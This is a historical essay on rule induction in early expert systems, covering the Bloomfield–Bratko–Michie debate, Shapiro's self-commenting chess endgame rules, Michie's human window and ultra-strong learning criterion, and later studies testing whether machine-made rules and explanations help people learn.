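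They also disagreed about attributes. Bloomfield borrowed an example from another critic, John Fox. If every patient in a training set has a different age, age will separate the examples perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with the disease. Bratko and Michie replied that induction helps experts to spot missing attributes and discard useless ones, and that the programs C4 and Assistant could reliably discard useless attributes even with noisy data, but Expert-Ease did not include those programs.

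On missing attributes, Bloomfield granted that a clash between two examples shows that something is wrong, but objected that an expert can remove it by adding any attribute that happens to tell the two cases apart. To know whether the attribute is the right one, the expert has to think hard about the subject, which is the slow work that induction was meant to avoid. Shapiro's experience supports both sides, since some clashes exposed real gaps and others led to long rounds of repairs.

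Bloomfield's own demonstration used ten points on a graph, each labelled "yes" if it lay on the line X = Y and "no" otherwise. The "yes" points included (1, 1), (3, 3) and (6, 6), and the "no" points included (2, 1) and (6, 7). A person sees the rule at once, but Expert-Ease tests one coordinate at a time against a number, so it can only cut the graph into rectangles and label each one. It classified the ten points correctly without finding the rule, and it classified new points by the rectangle they fell into. More examples would make the rectangles smaller, but the program still could not produce a diagonal line.

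Bratko and Michie called it a familiar fact that no rule can be more powerful than the language available for expressing it, whoever writes the rule. The difficulty disappears if the program has an attribute that is true when X equals Y, but only someone who already knows the answer would think of that attribute. A more modest addition, the difference X − Y, would also let the program find the rule with two tests, though a person would still have to supply it. Michie and Bain later used the same device on their chess data.

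In his rejoinder, Bloomfield added that an interviewer can ask for causes and justifications, which a table of examples leaves out. He wondered whether Bratko and Michie would use induction to pass on their own expertise in knowledge engineering or write the rules by hand.

Finally, Bratko and Michie appealed to experience. They wrote that induction had in many cases given "far better results than dialogue techniques" in speed, economy and accuracy, and criticised Bloomfield for ignoring this. Bloomfield replied that such results depended on their context and would do little to reassure a buyer who lacked their experience. Neither side had good data. Bloomfield mentioned his own experience with Expert-Ease but described no real project, and most of the industrial reports that Bratko and Michie cited came from Michie or the companies concerned.

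Bloomfield complained that they had answered only three of his seven concerns. One they did not answer was what happens when a user meets a case unlike any in the training set. He argued that an expert may notice that the rule no longer applies, but a less skilled user may force the case to fit, and a mistake could have serious consequences in a field such as nuclear power. The Slovenian steelworks later ran into a mild form of this problem. Its induced tree stopped giving satisfactory advice after the factory changed its emulsion and supplier, and new examples alone did not fix it. The developers had to go back to the expert and work out a new set of attributes.

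## Whether people can read and learn from induced rules

Bloomfield's warning about unskilled users in nuclear power resembled one of Michie's own worries. Michie expected industry to adopt rule induction because it produced fast programs cheaply, and he thought this would be dangerous if nobody could read them. His main example was Quinlan's chess tree, which had 177 nodes and baffled the chess masters. He said industrial associates had met the same problem in process control and in finding circuit board faults.

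### The case for readable rules

Michie was willing to accept a "black box" for some jobs, but not for very complex decisions with a great deal at stake, such as controlling a nuclear power station or running NORAD, the American nuclear warning system. His group had recently done a two-year study for the European Economic Community, and its findings on hand-written software were "worrying enough". Michie wrote that control software in many areas was already more opaque than was safe, and that a cheap source of unreadable code would make matters worse.

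Michie and Hayes-Michie later called their requirement a "principle of symmetry", meaning that both computers and human brains must be able to interpret the rules. They considered it "dangerous" to automate air traffic control or nuclear accident warnings without this symmetry.

Shapiro described two ways in which an unreadable system can fail even if its advice is good. Professionals may refuse to use it, although they know it outperforms them on average. Or they may use it but overrule it at the wrong moment, because they do not understand what its advice is meant to achieve.

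He took an example from Danny Kopec's thesis and a 1977 article in *New Scientist*. In 1975 the productivity of a rolling mill at the Hoogovens steelworks dropped abruptly, and a new, highly automated control system was suspected as the cause. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand how the system controlled the mill. They tended to stand "well back" and stepped in only when something was very clearly going wrong. By then it was late, and productivity fell below that of plants with traditional controls. The study recommended displays that would show operators the state of the process and also help them understand and predict the system's decisions.

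The mill's control system was conventional, not built by induction, and better training might have helped the operators as much as a more readable program. But the case suggests that operators' failure to understand a system can itself be harmful.

Shapiro also pointed out that refusing to automate might lead to deaths. This makes it hard to choose between programs when the most accurate one is not the most readable. Shapiro did not face that choice in the a7 endgame, because his readable rule was also completely correct.

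### The human window

In 1982 Michie gave a more general account of what makes a program readable. Most programs combine stored answers with computation. People have too much to remember if a program stores almost all its answers, and too much to calculate if it stores very little and relies on long searches. Michie called the range in between the "human window". Lun Ai and colleagues, in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), describe it as the class of programs whose balance of storage and computation suits human understanding.

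One of Shapiro's subproblems in king and pawn against king is whether the pawn can safely reach the far edge without any move by White's king. A table of answers would need 83,622 entries, one for each legal position. A simple search would look nine moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and might examine 30,000 positions to settle one case. Shapiro's induced tree needs at most eight tests, such as whether the black king can capture the pawn immediately.

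Eight tests are few enough to read, but some take work to apply. For two of them, a person at the board has to trace the black king's shortest route to a square, avoiding every square that the white king attacks, and find its length. The number of tests in the tree therefore understates the calculation required, because some of it goes into working out the attributes.

Shapiro concluded from his experiments that people can process a decision tree in their heads if it is linear and has no more than about seven tests. In a linear tree, each test leads to at most one further test, and every other branch ends in a decision. The umbrella tree is linear and has three tests.

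Michie built these limits into a language for rules called CDL-1 (Concept Description Language 1), which he set out in an internal memorandum at Intelligent Terminals in December 1982. Ivan Bratko wrote a program that generated only valid CDL-1 expressions, and Muggleton wrote a compiler for the language. A system restricted to CDL-1 could not produce anything like Quinlan's 177-node tree as a single rule, so someone would have to divide the problem first, as in structured induction. But the language restricted only the form of a rule, so it still allowed short rules with baffling attributes.

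The evidence for the limit of seven is weak. Shapiro seems to have generalised from the rules that he and a few colleagues could follow after weeks of working on them. One of those rules, his tree for a pawn on the edge of the board, exceeds the limit with ten tests in a single line. He did not report giving people trees of different lengths and counting their mistakes.

### Rules that print their own explanations

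Users also need to know why a rule gave a particular answer. Shapiro thought they had to be able to follow how the rule reached its answer in the case in front of them. Telling them that an expert had approved the rule, or giving them the whole rule to study, was not enough. He used self-commenting, a technique based on a proposal by Michie, to provide these explanations.

The expert writes a plain English question for each attribute and subproblem, and a text for each possible answer. When the rule runs, the program prints the question as it starts each test and the answer as it finishes. It indents the questions within a subproblem beneath that subproblem.

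In Shapiro's worked example, White has a king on g8 and a pawn on a7, and Black has a king on c7 and a rook on d4. The commentary begins with the main question, whether White has a won position, and then goes through simpler ones. White cannot safely capture the rook, no black piece controls the promotion square, and White is not in stalemate. There is no delayed skewer or threat of checkmate, and the white king is neither in check nor in the pawn's way, so it causes no delay.

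The last part of the commentary covers a possible double attack. The white king is on an edge, the black king is not in the way, the new queen will not attack the black king, and the black king controls the "intersect point", which is d8 here. Black therefore has a double attack, and White cannot force a win. Once White has a queen on a8, Black's rook can move to d8, where the black king protects it, and attack both the white king and the queen.

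The full commentary has 19 questions, and the answer to the first one comes last. This matches the order the program works in but is awkward to read, so Shapiro considered two alternatives. One starts with the facts and builds to the conclusion. The other, Bratko's idea, also leaves out any test that made no difference to the result. For this position it needs only the four facts about the double attack, followed by the conclusions that Black can delay the promotion and that White has not won.

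Kopec compared the three versions for this position. He liked the shortest best and the original least, and thought the shortest would probably be all an expert user needed. That is one strong player's opinion of one example. A beginner might want the steps it leaves out, and Shapiro acknowledged that even a reader who knew the subject might find the short version incomplete if he had a slightly different rule in mind. Shapiro had not yet written the software to rearrange the text.

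The evidence that the original version helped with debugging is somewhat better. It let the expert see at a glance which attribute had given the wrong result. Shapiro had previously taken about twenty times as long to correct errors as subtle as the last 15 in the a7 rule. But he was also using the new database by then, and he did not separate the two effects.

### Rules that improve on the expert's own

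Michie argued that a machine could put an expert's knowledge into words better than the expert could. By 1986 he was calling this "superarticulacy". He had already described "new and improved codifications" as a separate product of knowledge engineering, which experts could use as reference material whether or not anyone ran the program. His example was a soybean pathologist who adopted the machine's rules.

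Shapiro also turned his a7 rule into a tutorial manual by rearranging its self-commenting text and adding a few keywords. He thought the manual could "plainly" be useful for teaching.

Neither case shows that people who read such rules become better at the task. The pathologist was already an expert, and Shapiro did not report trying the manual on learners. He said that he had known nothing about the endgame when he started and could later discuss it with Kopec on equal terms, but he had spent weeks building the rule rather than just reading it.

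In work that the US Army funded between 1984 and 1986, Michie and Hayes-Michie investigated inductive systems as a way to teach elementary algebra to children, and described the results of a pilot as positive. They also wrote that, in other projects, machine-made rules had dramatically helped users understand their subjects. They gave no scores for either claim.

Their larger ambition was to teach experts things that no human had been able to master. To find a suitable subject, they had Roycroft study the endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight, and later tested him on it. He had mastered only part of the endgame, which gives an idea of how far one leading specialist could get. A test of Michie's method would also need people who had learned the same endgame from induced rules.

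### Testing the rules on people

*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) describes three criteria for machine learning that Michie proposed in 1988. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions become more accurate with more data. The strong criterion also requires the program to express what it has learned in symbolic form, such as a rule. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach that rule to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied only the training data.

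By this standard, even Quinlan's unreadable chess tree counts as strong learning, because a decision tree is a symbolic rule. Only the ultra-strong criterion captures what Michie wanted from an expert system, and researchers have to test people to check whether a system meets it.

In a study published in 2018, Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues defined the comprehensibility of a rule P for a group of people S, written C(S, P), as the average accuracy with which members of the group can use the rule to classify randomly chosen new cases. People study the rule briefly and then classify the cases without seeing it again. The average time they spend studying the rule is measured separately and called inspection time. Because comprehensibility depends on the group, the same rule may score higher with chess masters than with beginners.

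Shapiro could have tested his manual by having one group read it and another study example positions, then asking both to judge new positions from memory. The manual would meet the ultra-strong criterion only if its readers did better than the group that had only the examples.

Muggleton and his colleagues made this kind of comparison using inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules that can describe relations between objects, as Cigol's rules did. Participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from the training examples, but they could apply the program's definition of it to new cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

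The result supports Michie's belief that a machine can find a rule that people miss and express it in a form they can use, but it does not show how often this happens. A written definition helps most when people find a concept hard to learn from examples, as they did here, and could help much less when they can work out the concept themselves.

A machine's explanation can also make people worse at a task. Ai and colleagues, in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), called such explanations harmful, and they found both benefit and harm. To account for the harm, they developed Michie's human window into what they called a "cognitive window". They reasoned that a learner trying to understand a rule has to search through the rules that the available concepts could form, and that if there are too many for working memory, the machine's rule will do more harm than good.

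This complicates Michie's argument about safety. A control system could print all its rules and still leave its operators worse off than if they had learned the job without the rules. The designers would have to test the explanations on the operators, and Kopec's approval of a commentary does not replace such a test.

In their 2022 study, Ai and colleagues found that people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity. This fits Michie's account of how a master trains an apprentice, and it resembles the bottom-up order of structured induction. Ai and colleagues also compared people who reuse concepts they have learned with programs that reuse earlier definitions in a new task. Their finding is somewhat encouraging for teaching from structured rules, though they did not test Shapiro's trees.

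Other researchers have tried to teach people without a symbolic rule. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, stores what it learned in a neural network. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to teach top grandmasters concepts found inside the program. Each grandmaster first attempted 12 to 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. The researchers then showed them the same puzzles with AlphaZero's suggested moves, and finally set the same number of new puzzles on the same concepts.

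The grandmasters had to learn from examples of good play, as in Michie's apprenticeship, but with the machine as the master. AlphaZero would not meet his strong criterion because it does not state a rule. The design also differs from his ultra-strong test. All the grandmasters went through the same three stages, so a better score at the end could come from practice as well as from AlphaZero's moves. Separating the two effects would require another group that practised on the puzzles without seeing the moves.

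Large language models can put a learned rule into ordinary prose, which Shapiro's experts had to do by hand for every question and answer. However, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations from such models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about. Shapiro's experts needed a similar skill when they looked for positions where the current rule would fail.
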